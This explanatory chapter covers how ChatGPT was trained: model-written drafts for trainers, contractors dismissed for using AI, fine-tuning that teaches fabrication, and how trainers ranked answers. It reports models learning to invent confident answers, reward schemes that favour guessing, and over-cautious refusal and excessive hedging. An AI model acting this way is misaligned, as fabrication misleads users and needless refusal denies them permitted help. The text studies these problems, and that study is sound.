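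Nobody edited drafts by hand in these experiments. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent, in which a model does the rewriting. The researchers showed the model an expert's answer and asked it to respond in its own way, which produced roughly the expert's content in the model's phrasing. On a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them after seeing the expert's answers. Its rewritten answers were 0.68 nats from its usual output, while a copy fine-tuned directly on the expert's answers was 1.26 nats away.

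Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers also worked better than fine-tuning on the originals. The best results came from a method in which the model wrote its own answers during training, and the researchers adjusted its token probabilities towards those it would have given after seeing the expert's answer. This took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did not help a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples.

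The method worked poorly when the new behaviour was very different from the old, such as when a model that normally gave direct answers had to learn to write out its reasoning. Turning a base model into a chat assistant is also a big change. A base model would have produced many drafts that weren't worth editing, so OpenAI more likely took its suggestions from a model that could already follow instructions, though this is an inference. If that model was much stronger than the one in training, or from a different family, its drafts would have saved time without being especially easy for the model in training to learn.

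Rewritten answers can pass on unwanted phrasing. Some models in the self-distillation experiments began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because the answers they learned from began that way. ChatGPT's trainers could similarly have left stock phrases from the model's suggestions in their answers. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed this to biases in the training data and over-optimisation, and didn't mention the suggestions.

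Other developers have been more open about editing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori and colleagues at Meta, annotators who had picked the better of two answers could then improve it by hand or by prompting the model to revise it. Meta ranked the edited version above both original answers. For its HelpSteer3 dataset (2025), the chip company Nvidia had people edit model answers in line with written feedback, to train a model to do the editing. In both cases people started from a model's answer, as ChatGPT's trainers could, but their edits were not used to write a chatbot's first demonstrations.

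### How a draft influences the person who edits it

Trainers could correct only the problems they noticed, and reading a suggestion first may have made them less likely to notice what it left out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with suggestions shift from coming up with ideas to judging and elaborating on the suggested ones. For example, a trainer who would otherwise have asked how warm the kitchen was might not think of it after reading a fluent draft about yeast.

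Model-written suggestions can have a large effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that proposed a continuation whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly prompted it to argue for one side. The assistant ran on text-davinci-002, which belongs to the same family of models as ChatGPT. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and an assistant that opposed social media had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

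Laziness explains only part of this influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. The influence was strongest on people who finished quickly, but those who took four to six minutes still differed from the control group by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation for participants overall. Some also seem to have changed their minds. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

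Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. Even among those who disagreed with its position, only 30% did. However, the researchers had made the model as opinionated as they could, and they tested only one topic, chosen because most people don't have entrenched views on it.

Agarwal and colleagues did not instruct GPT-4o to take any side, but it still tended to suggest pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (the maximum is 1), a shift of a little under half a standard deviation. Texts also became more alike within each country, and the Indian texts moved further towards the Americans' natural style than the American texts moved towards the Indians'.

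A simple classifier correctly identified an author's country 91% of the time when people wrote alone and 84% of the time when they had suggestions. For the emails to the boss, which contain no dishes or festivals that would reveal the author's country, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Participants accepted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the suggestions in each text, and in about 60% of the texts they changed or deleted at least one they had accepted, but this casual editing did not remove the model's influence.

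Schroeder and colleagues tested how suggestions affect people's judgement rather than their writing. Their 410 crowdworkers read quotes about vaccines and local problems and decided which of several dozen labels applied, with five people judging each quote. In the main experiment, a majority of the five agreed with only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. The suggestions also changed what the results seemed to show about the speakers. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data was applied to 4 of 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them.

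Developers often use agreement between annotators to judge whether data is reliable. This check is weaker when annotators have seen the same suggestion, because they will agree more often whether or not it is right. Assisted labels also inflate a model's score. GPT-4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, though its answers were the same.

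### What this means for ChatGPT's trainers

The people in these experiments were paid too, but they spent less than an hour on unfamiliar tasks that mostly had no right answer. OpenAI's trainers had a clearer standard because they could compare a draft with what the company wanted from the assistant, which was not their personal opinions or food preferences. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who they say may be harder to influence.

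But trainers presumably saw suggestions for much longer than an hour. They may have become better at spotting the usual faults, or they may have got used to them. None of the three studies followed people for long enough to tell.

The suggestions probably influenced trainers least where a draft broke an explicit rule or made an error the trainer could recognise, and most where the instructions let the trainer choose which points to include, in what order, and at what length. Some of the resulting sameness would have been welcome, since a chatbot should have a consistent manner. Plausible factual errors are more worrying, because if several trainers leave the same one in their drafts, the chatbot learns it from demonstrations that all appear to have human approval.

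If the suggestions also covered the user's messages, the sameness would have been plainly harmful, because invented users were already tidier than real ones.

OpenAI could have measured the suggestions' influence by withholding them for a random sample of messages and comparing the results. It has not published such a comparison.

### Contractors who use AI without permission

People who do this kind of work have also turned to language models on their own initiative. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between a third and just under half of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used one. The sample was small and the task was unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the figure does not describe crowdwork in general, but it suggests that some workers were using language models within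 months of ChatGPT's release.

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI to do it. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, some of whose colleagues rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. One contractor said that using AI is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

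According to one document, contractors who check other people's work may not use Grammarly or AI translation to write their feedback. They also may not use AI detectors, because these are unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell someone they suspect of using AI what gave it away, since that would make it easier to hide next time.

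In 2022, OpenAI gave its trainers model-written text, but its contractors now lose their jobs for using it. The two practices differ in how much the developer can check. A developer that supplies the drafts knows which model wrote them and can record every change. It can discard answers that trainers accepted too quickly, or check whether they correct errors planted in the drafts. It can also draw the drafts from the model it is training, which makes them easy for that model to learn. It is not known whether OpenAI did any of this for ChatGPT. When a contractor secretly pastes in an answer from another chatbot, the developer has no record of the original and pays for human judgement that it may not have received.

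The problem is worse for ratings than for written answers. A trainer who edits a draft leaves visible changes, but a rating copied from a chatbot looks the same as a person's own. The developer then trains its model on another model's preferences, believing they are human.

Cox also raises the possibility of model collapse, in which models trained on model-written text get worse over time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) notes that the dismissals do not prove this has happened to OpenAI's models. The research it cites concerns indiscriminate use of generated text, whereas a draft that a knowledgeable person has corrected contains information the model did not have, though how much depends on how carefully that person read it.

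## Supervised fine-tuning on the mixed data, and why it can teach a model to make things up

OpenAI mixed the trainers' conversations with the older InstructGPT demonstrations and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model to imitate the result. Schulman told Patel that the team wanted "the best of both worlds". The chat models were easier to use and more accurate about their own limitations, while the instruction data covered the wide range of tasks customers had brought to the API. OpenAI did not disclose the proportions.

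### The demonstrations from InstructGPT

The InstructGPT half of the data is well documented, at least as it stood in early 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 12,725 prompts, each with an answer written by a trainer. Customers submitted 1,430 of them. Trainers wrote the other 11,295, because customers rarely typed plain instructions before there was a model that could follow them.

Trainers wrote some prompts as arbitrary tasks and based others on uses that companies had described when applying for access to the API. A third kind of prompt gave an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled positive or negative. The researchers turned each of these into several training prompts by using one example at a time as the question and leaving the rest in the prompt. There were therefore well under 12,725 distinct instructions.

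This also made the prompts long and the answers short. Including the validation data, trainers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, and half of those answers had 18 tokens or fewer. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers 88. By these averages, the answers total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of the instructions as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher.

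A chatbot trained only on these answers would probably have been terse. ChatGPT was long-winded, so its wordiness must have come from either the new conversations or the later training on rankings.

### Turning an instruction into a dialogue

The simplest way to convert a demonstration into a dialogue is to make the instruction a user message and the answer an assistant message. For example, one of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. In the dialogue, this request goes between markers that open and close the user message, and the five ideas go between the markers of the assistant message.

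OpenAI did not publish the format it used for ChatGPT's training. The nearest documented example is Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, which OpenAI described in March 2023 when it offered gpt-3.5-turbo to developers. In ChatML, every message starts with a special token, the name of a role (system, user or assistant) and a line break, and ends with another special token. The system message contains general instructions for the conversation.

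The role name indicates whose message the model should write next, and the closing token marks the end of that message. When the model generates this token, the program stops sampling and waits for the user. Without it, a model trained on dialogues might write the user's next message too.

Some demonstrations are harder to convert to dialogue. About 18% of the training prompts were the beginning of a text for the model to continue, such as the first line of a story, which would be an odd message to send an assistant without explanation. Other prompts already contained a chat. One example in the paper describes a friendly AI assistant, scripts an exchange with a customer who wants to cancel a subscription, and stops where the assistant should reply. OpenAI could have left such a script inside one user message, which would train the model to continue scripts on request, or split it into separate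 messages, which would train the model to reply as the assistant. It is not known which it did.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pre-training loss with one common addition, a mask that selects the tokens to learn from:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's messages, including the closing token, and 0 for everything else. The model still conditions on the user's messages, but its predictions of those tokens don't count toward the loss. If $m_t$ were 1 everywhere, the model would also learn to write like a user.

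Prompts contain about 90% of the tokens in the InstructGPT data, so without a mask they would also account for about 90% of the terms in the loss. It is not known whether OpenAI masked the user's tokens for ChatGPT, and there is little published evidence on how much masking matters. In the online thread *Sam Marks's Shortform*, one researcher reported that models trained for safety experiments learned a desired behaviour with less disruption to their other abilities when the loss covered only the assistant's tokens. According to another comment, ordinary commercial training would probably produce few odd effects.

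### Sixteen passes through the same answers

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations started getting worse after the first pass. Engineers usually stop there, because the model has begun to memorise its training examples. The team kept going because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

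These measures can give conflicting results because validation loss depends on one trainer's exact words, whereas people rate the answers that the model writes itself. In the bread example, the trainer wrote "Chilly dough wants three hours." If training shifts probability toward the model's usual phrasing, the probability of "chilly" might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. That would add 2.3 to the loss on that word, even though users wouldn't mind a different one. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it.

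For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers chose the final supervised models by how the reward model scored their responses to validation prompts, because those scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of training, therefore relied on the reward model from the second step.

The models they selected this way served as a baseline for comparison. PPO started from different supervised models, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pre-training text mixed in. The team chose these for low loss on both kinds of text. OpenAI did not disclose how many passes it used for ChatGPT, though the number affects how much a model learns to make things up.

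### Why the right answer depends on the model

At launch, OpenAI gave three reasons why it was hard to stop ChatGPT from writing plausible falsehoods. First, nothing checked the facts during reinforcement learning, because the reward was a prediction of what trainers would prefer. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Third, supervised training could mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows.

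Schulman explained the last of these in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In his example, as the news site The Decoder reported it, the training data includes a question about the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film on the character Han Solo. The correct answer is *Solo*.

Suppose a trainer correctly answers a question with the title of a film that the model's pre-training text never mentioned. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss by making the model memorise this title, but it can also do so by making film titles in general more likely after similar questions. In the second case, the model learns to make up a title, in the same confident form, when a user asks about another film that was missing from its training text.

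Now suppose the model has read plenty about the film, but the trainer has never heard of it and writes "I don't know". The model learns to withhold a fact that it could have given. The four possible cases are:

| | Trainer writes "*Solo*" | Trainer writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the fact** | Learns to state what it knows | Learns to hold back |
| **Model lacks the fact** | Learns to guess | Learns to admit ignorance |

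A trainer decides whether a demonstration answers the question or admits not knowing, but can't see whether the model knows the answer. More careful fact-checking would not help, because it brings the demonstration closer to the truth, and that may take it further from what the model knows.

A small calculation shows why imitation favours guessing. Suppose the model can narrow the title down to 20 equally likely candidates. If it gives each a probability of 1/20, the loss on the right one is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. If it gives half of its probability to "I don't know", each title gets 1/40 and the loss rises to about 3.7. When trainers always write a title, any probability given to "I don't know" raises the loss. The model that fits the demonstrations best therefore always names a title, and is wrong 19 times out of 20.

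The argument is older than ChatGPT and covers more than facts. Researchers call this kind of imitation behaviour cloning, and Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) considers a demonstrator who acts on some information $h$ that the model cannot see. The model can only match the average over everything $h$ might have been:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then acting as if the guess were an observation. Gao gives the example of asking questions. A demonstrator who already has the information asks fewer questions than the model should, and the model learns to ask equally few. It guesses the missing information instead, and nothing in its output shows that it guessed.

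This also applies to conversations in which one trainer wrote both roles. A trainer who has imagined a cold kitchen may have the assistant recommend a warmer spot without asking about the temperature. The conversation never mentions that the kitchen is cold, so training on it teaches the model to assume so instead of asking. ChatGPT did tend to guess what users meant, and the two-role format may have contributed to this, although OpenAI did not suggest this explanation.

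The mismatch does not arise when trainers know what the model can do. That is probably part of why about 30 examples were enough to stop early versions from claiming to have sent emails. No version could send one, so the trainers always knew the right answer. They had no comparable way to tell which films the model knew.

### What rewards can teach that imitation cannot

Schulman divided fabrications into two types. Some come from continuing a pattern, such as keeping up a confident tone, accepting a false premise or sticking to an earlier mistake. Others are wrong guesses. He thought demonstrations were useful because they could show the assistant expressing doubt, disputing a premise or admitting an error. These examples teach the model that it can reply in such ways, but not when to do so, because the trainers chose the occasions based on their own knowledge.

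Schulman told Patel that base models end up well calibrated because their training makes them put a probability on every possible continuation. In the lecture he argued that models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they can answer correctly. They must still learn to hedge based on that estimate, and he expected reinforcement learning to teach them this.

To see how it could, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer would be right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

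$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$ the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with $k = 3$ it should answer only above 75%. Nobody has to find out what the model knows. It attempts each question, and training makes it more likely to answer the kinds of question on which its attempts succeed and to hedge on the others.

The same formula shows how rewards can encourage guessing. If wrong answers carry no penalty, $k$ is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala presented theoretical work with Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Eddie Zhang. They prove that pre-training encourages models to produce some false statements, and argue that later training makes the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. On this view, switching from imitation to reinforcement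 learning doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the result depends on how the scoring treats an admission of ignorance.

OpenAI could not set $k$ directly for ChatGPT, because its reward came from rankings. A ranking shows which of two answers is better but not by how much, and Schulman considered this too weak a signal for learning exactly when to hedge. Trainers also lacked the information to check every claim, so they could favor an answer based on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers were even harder to check, since one wrong line could be hidden among a hundred lines of working code.

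Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the supervised model. Gao had also pointed out that this penalty discourages useful changes in how often the model hedges as strongly as it discourages any other change.

Schulman was still fairly optimistic. He told Patel that blatant fabrication was something "you could make a lot of progress on with pretty straightforward methods". InstructGPT offers some support. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But this compares a model that went through the whole training process with a base model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewards. It also concerns a different kind of mistake, since the prompt contained all the facts the model needed.

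### Experiments with facts the model did not know

The mismatch was mostly a conjecture until researchers could measure what a model knew before fine-tuning it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

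The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, they had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data made almost no difference to the results. After 50 epochs they had memorised everything, and a copy trained only on unknown facts had fallen from 37.5% correct at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A copy trained on facts that the model had sometimes got right barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

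Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a regression:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The regression explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also spread, at less than half the strength, to types of question absent from the training data. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. This fits the idea that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing, and is hard to explain as confusion between similar facts.

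This was one model answering short questions, and the study counted every wrong answer as a fabrication. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked more closely at what models say when they don't know, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They proposed that a model learns one all-purpose blind guess for unfamiliar questions, namely whatever distribution of answers gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

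$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\mathrm{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

$D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$. The question does not appear in $P(y)$, so the guess is blind. To test this, they arranged multiple-choice data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C. A model whose unfamiliar examples had answers spread evenly over all four letters moved towards an even spread instead.

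Both teams also found that imitation can teach a model to admit ignorance if someone first measures what it knows. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the fine-tuned model abstained more as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often however familiar the question was. Trainers who hedge according to their own knowledge would produce a model somewhere between these two. So Schulman's claim should be narrowed to say that imitation fails to teach hedging when the people writing the demonstrations can't see what the model knows.

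Even well-placed hedging loses some right answers. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of one dataset in the same way. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary version answered all of them and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers fell too, from 43% to about 36%. This is the trade-off behind OpenAI's complaint that a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered.

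Kang and colleagues tested the argument about rewards as well, using PPO. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could do no worse. When abstaining cost nothing, it learned to abstain. (By the reasoning above, it should answer when it is more than 60% likely to be right.)

With longer answers, the reward model has to judge claims that it may not know to be true, so the mismatch can reappear there. Kang and colleagues had models write biographies and film or book plots, and compared two reward models. One had learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which knew more than Llama 2 and often wrote true statements that were unfamiliar to the reward model. It consequently gave unfamiliar statements scores that were too high. The other had learned from Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar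 statements were mostly false. The share of true statements in the finished models' answers was:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The last model improved by writing far fewer false statements than the supervised one, while writing at least as many true ones. ChatGPT's trainers also ranked answers from the chatbot itself, which resembles the better arrangement. But Kang and colleagues labelled their data with an automatic fact-checker that had access to reference texts, while OpenAI depended on what its trainers noticed.

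What happens inside the model is less clear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) discusses a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. This would make a model repeat particular names from its fine-tuning data, whereas a model guessing blindly could give any answer of the right kind. Both could happen at once.

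These results suggest that supervised fine-tuning did ChatGPT limited damage if it was brief. InstructGPT's PPO training started from models fine-tuned for two passes, which would be well short of the point where unknown facts did harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, while sixteen passes would be past it. The comparison is rough, because larger models tend to memorise faster and the learning rates differed. The demonstrations were also less risky than quiz questions, since over a quarter of InstructGPT's training prompts supplied the information needed for the answer.

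Suggestions written by the model being trained would have reduced the risk further, because they would mostly contain facts it could already produce. Gekhman and colleagues point to a similar result from Lin and colleagues (2024), whose model was less factual after fine-tuning on text written with the help of retrieved documents than after fine-tuning on text from the pre-trained model alone. Trainers' corrections would still have introduced new facts, so the edits that most improved a demonstration's accuracy were also the most likely to teach the model to guess. To address this problem in Llama 3, Meta later tried to keep its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

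## How trainers ranked alternative answers, and whose judgement the rankings record

After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI had a chatbot that could hold a conversation, so trainers no longer had to write the assistant's messages. They talked to the chatbot as users and judged its replies. Judging is usually easier than writing, just as it was easier to recognise a good backflip than to demonstrate one.

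### One message from the bread conversation

Suppose a trainer plays the baker from the earlier example, and this time the chatbot itself gives the bad advice about dissolving the yeast. The trainer objects, as before, and mentions that the kitchen was 16 degrees. The chatbot replies, the trainer asks how to tell when the dough is ready, and the chatbot replies again.

The conversation now contains three model-written messages. OpenAI picks one at random, say the second, and has the model answer the trainer's objection several more times. Because sampling is random, the answers differ. Four of them might be:

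- A concedes the point about the yeast and says that dough at 16 degrees may need three hours.
- B says the same and adds two paragraphs of general advice about flour and kneading.
- C insists that the yeast needed dissolving and recommends a warmer spot.
- D concedes the point and recommends doubling the yeast.

A trainer might rank answer A first, B and D tied for second, and C last. This gives five usable comparisons, because A beats the other three and B and D both beat C. The tie between B and D adds no comparison if OpenAI discarded ties, as it did for InstructGPT. Another trainer might prefer B because it looks more thorough.

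OpenAI said that trainers ranked "two or more" responses, but did not disclose how many they usually saw, whether the original message was among them, or whether the trainer who had held the conversation also did the ranking. The last point matters because anyone other than the trainer who played the baker would have to infer from the text what the baker wanted. InstructGPT's trainers had to do this with every customer's prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that trainers could misread what the customer had meant.

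Picking the message at random has two advantages. If trainers had chosen which messages to compare, they would probably have picked memorable failures, and the data would have included too little of the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. Random picking also includes messages from late in a conversation, where the chatbot has to keep track of what the user said earlier and deal with its own previous statements. In the demonstrations, a person had written or approved everything before each answer, but here the model itself gave the bad advice about dissolving yeast, so ranking A above C teaches it to retract a mistake it really makes.

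Trainers still judge early replies more often, because every conversation has a first reply and only long ones have a fourth. If half the conversations contain two replies and half contain four, and OpenAI picks one reply at random from each, three quarters of the judgements concern the first or second reply. Rare problems also stay rare in the data. If one reply in a thousand contains dangerous advice, OpenAI will pick one of those replies about once in a thousand conversations.

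Each alternative was a single message, so nobody judged how the conversation would have turned out. Suppose OpenAI had picked the chatbot's first reply for ranking, and one alternative asked about the temperature of the kitchen while another gave some reasonable general tips. The question helps only after the user answers it, and the trainer had to imagine the rest of that exchange. An answer that already looks complete has an advantage in such a comparison. This may be another reason why ChatGPT guessed what users meant instead of asking, though OpenAI has not suggested it. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged single replies, but the reply they chose stayed in the conversation, so they saw where it led.

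### Four to nine answers at a time

OpenAI documented the details of ranking only for InstructGPT, whose trainers worked with single prompts. For each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues showed a trainer four to nine completions. The trainer first rated the overall quality of each completion from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. Early on, the researchers asked whether a completion was "potentially harmful", but they dropped this question because trainers had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

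On the next screen, the trainer sorted the completions from best to worst. A published screenshot shows five ranks and summaries of a news article about parrots. The researchers encouraged ties when two completions seemed about equally good. They used the ratings and flags to measure their models, but trained the reward model on the rankings alone. Rating the completions first presumably also ensured that trainers read them all before sorting.

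The researchers told trainers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear or required expertise they lacked. This kept uninformed guesses out of the data, but it must also have left difficult technical questions underrepresented.

A ranking of $K$ completions contains one comparison for every pair:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. To rank nine answers, a trainer reads the prompt and each answer once. To collect the 36 comparisons separately, trainers would have to read 72 answers and read or recall the prompt 36 times. Ranking saves even more reading for a chatbot, where the trainer may have to read a long conversation before judging the next message.

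However, the 36 comparisons are not independent, because a trainer who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Thirty-six separate yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 36 bits of information. Nine completions have $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits. The ranking therefore provides about half as much information for an eighth of the reading.

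The training set for InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 prompts, which works out at between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers before the researchers removed ties. Customers submitted 26,584 of the prompts and trainers wrote 6,623, whereas trainers wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations. The average customer contributed 5.35 prompts, which implies roughly 5,000 customers. About 40 trainers ranked the answers. Most comparisons had only one judge, to save money, so each trainer must have ranked answers to more than 800 prompts on average.

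### Who ranked InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI hired these contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale, the data company. Some customers' prompts were toxic, sexual or political, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice and respond well, so they gave candidates a screening test in four parts:

1. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings. The researchers compared the results with their own labels.
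2. Candidates ranked completions for customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups, and the law did not allow them to hire by demographic criteria.

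The researchers looked for about 75% agreement in the first two parts and an average grade of 6 in the third, but chose subjectively in the end. In three of the four parts, candidates did well by judging or writing as OpenAI's researchers would. The team's rankings would therefore have leaned towards the researchers' taste even without instructions.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The published percentages correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries; one person apparently didn't answer the question about nationality. Fourteen were under 35 and nobody was over 64. Seventeen had a university degree, seven of them a master's. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, though the paper doesn't give the rate. More than half of the team did not respond, so these figures are only a rough guide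 to who did the ranking.

Trainers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. The researchers called this "quite high" for such a complex task, and it is close to the 73% that OpenAI's own researchers had reached with each other when they compared summaries. The researchers also hired a separate group from the same two vendors, without a screening test, and did not use its judgements for training. Trainers in this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The screening was meant to find people who recognise sensitive content, and it may have done so, but the screened trainers did not agree with each other unusually often.

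It is hard to know what the disagreement consists of. Suppose there is a better answer in every pair and each trainer independently picks it with probability $p$. Two trainers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. On this reading, trainers have the same standard and make a mistake about one time in six. But the formula gives the same result if nobody makes mistakes and 84% of trainers always prefer one style of answer while 16% always prefer another. In the first case, collecting more judgements brings the data closer to a shared standard. In the second, it only measures more precisely which group is larger. Several judgements of the same pairs by the same people could help to tell these apart, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one.

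### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

Trainers needed a rule for cases where the most helpful answer was not the most truthful or the least harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told trainers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. For the final evaluation of the models, they told trainers that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks.

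Suppose a customer asks for a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited. One completion is a lively, convincing review, and another is a refusal to write a fake one, with reasons. The review should probably rank first under the training instructions, but the refusal has a much better chance under the evaluation instructions.

The evaluation instructions made an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, trainers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

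The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They gave these second priority during training because putting them first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet decided how to do that. What a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may start turning down innocent requests too. The resulting models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, which the researchers described as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3.

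Instructions to trainers could also shape the model in ways the researchers had not intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. The researchers suspected that it hedged so much partly because they had told trainers to reward humility about the limits of knowledge.

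OpenAI must have changed the instructions for ChatGPT, at least on refusals, because it wanted the chatbot to decline inappropriate requests. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that trainers had to rank the model's answers by a list of criteria. According to the same interview, nobody at the company deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". It emerged during training because trainers ranked answers containing it highly. They probably did so because the phrase was an easy way to meet the requirement that the assistant make clear it was an AI.

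### ChatGPT's trainers and the workers at Sama

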